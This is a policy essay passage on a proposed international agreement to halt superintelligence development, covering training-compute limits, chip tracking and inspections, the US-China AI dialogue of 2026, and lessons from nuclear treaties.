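In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start with the two states that the other designs leave until last. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction. They want to prevent anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which they think could take decades.

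They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else did. The agreement therefore needs both of them to lead it and everyone else to follow. It would work like this:

1. Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
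2. Intelligence services and police locate existing AI chips, and the members track new ones from the factory.
3. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, must keep the hardware in a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing AI, which remains legal, or training something new.
5. Members also restrict research that would lead towards superintelligence or defeat the inspections. They check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods.

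A council initially made up of the United States and China governs the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join because of the two powers' influence and because governments will come to understand the danger better. Members could offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and sanction those that refuse.

The nuclear record supports this order of events, although that is an inference Scher and colleagues do not make. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the NPT, and nearly every other state then joined and accepted inspections. States without nuclear weapons began the nuclear ban, which has 75 parties, none of them nuclear-armed. Scher and colleagues' proposal also avoids the NPT's worst inequality, because the leading states would accept the same limit on AI training as everyone else.

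But other countries would live under rules that two governments supervise and can change. Resentment of the NPT's unequal terms eventually helped produce the ban treaty. An AI agreement run by two powers could work for years and still create the same resentment, particularly if the council raised the limit when it suited its members.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. Finke thinks that unless the members can physically shut down one another's chips, little except damage to its reputation would deter a great power from cheating. That may not be enough when the reward for cheating is a decisive lead.

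### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China are not negotiating anything like this. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, but notes that both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no agreed definition of an AI incident.

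Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims would limit what either country builds.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session.

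The most concrete result came on 20 November, when Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Four days before Bessent spoke, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

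### Would an outsiders' treaty help or disrupt these talks?

Governments outside the dialogue might fear that a treaty of their own would spoil it. The nuclear case gives this fear some support. The United States treated the ban as a threat to its alliances before drafting began, and an AI treaty aimed at American companies could provoke a similar reaction. At the UN Security Council, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has already rejected centralised international control of AI. China could add to American suspicion by praising the treaty, since Washington might then see it as a Chinese project. In 2017 China spoke warmly of the nuclear ban talks without attending them, and it could again use praise to look cooperative without committing to anything.

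The nuclear ban gives little reason to think that an AI treaty without the leading AI states would end talks between great powers. Critics predicted that the ban would badly damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but there is little evidence that it has. American and Russian arms control broke down over other disputes. The US–China dialogue on AI is much more likely to fail because of chip restrictions, cyberattacks or Taiwan than because countries such as Norway and Kenya sign a treaty.

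The treaty's contents would matter more than its existence. An embargo, or a text that condemned the leading companies, would give Washington and Beijing an excuse to dismiss it. A treaty that required members to report serious AI incidents would have to define them, which the two governments have not done, and they could use that definition without joining. Members could also develop methods for inspecting data centres and test those methods on their own territory. No nuclear-armed state gave the nuclear ban's members a chance to practise verification on a real warhead, but many of these countries have data centres full of the relevant chips.

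This kind of technical work would help the dialogue only if somebody presented it to the two governments. Britain is well placed to try. It did not sign the September appeal, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global AI agreement. Britain also chairs the G20 in 2027, and AI will be prominent on the agenda (Chatham House, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and several of the countries that signed the appeal.
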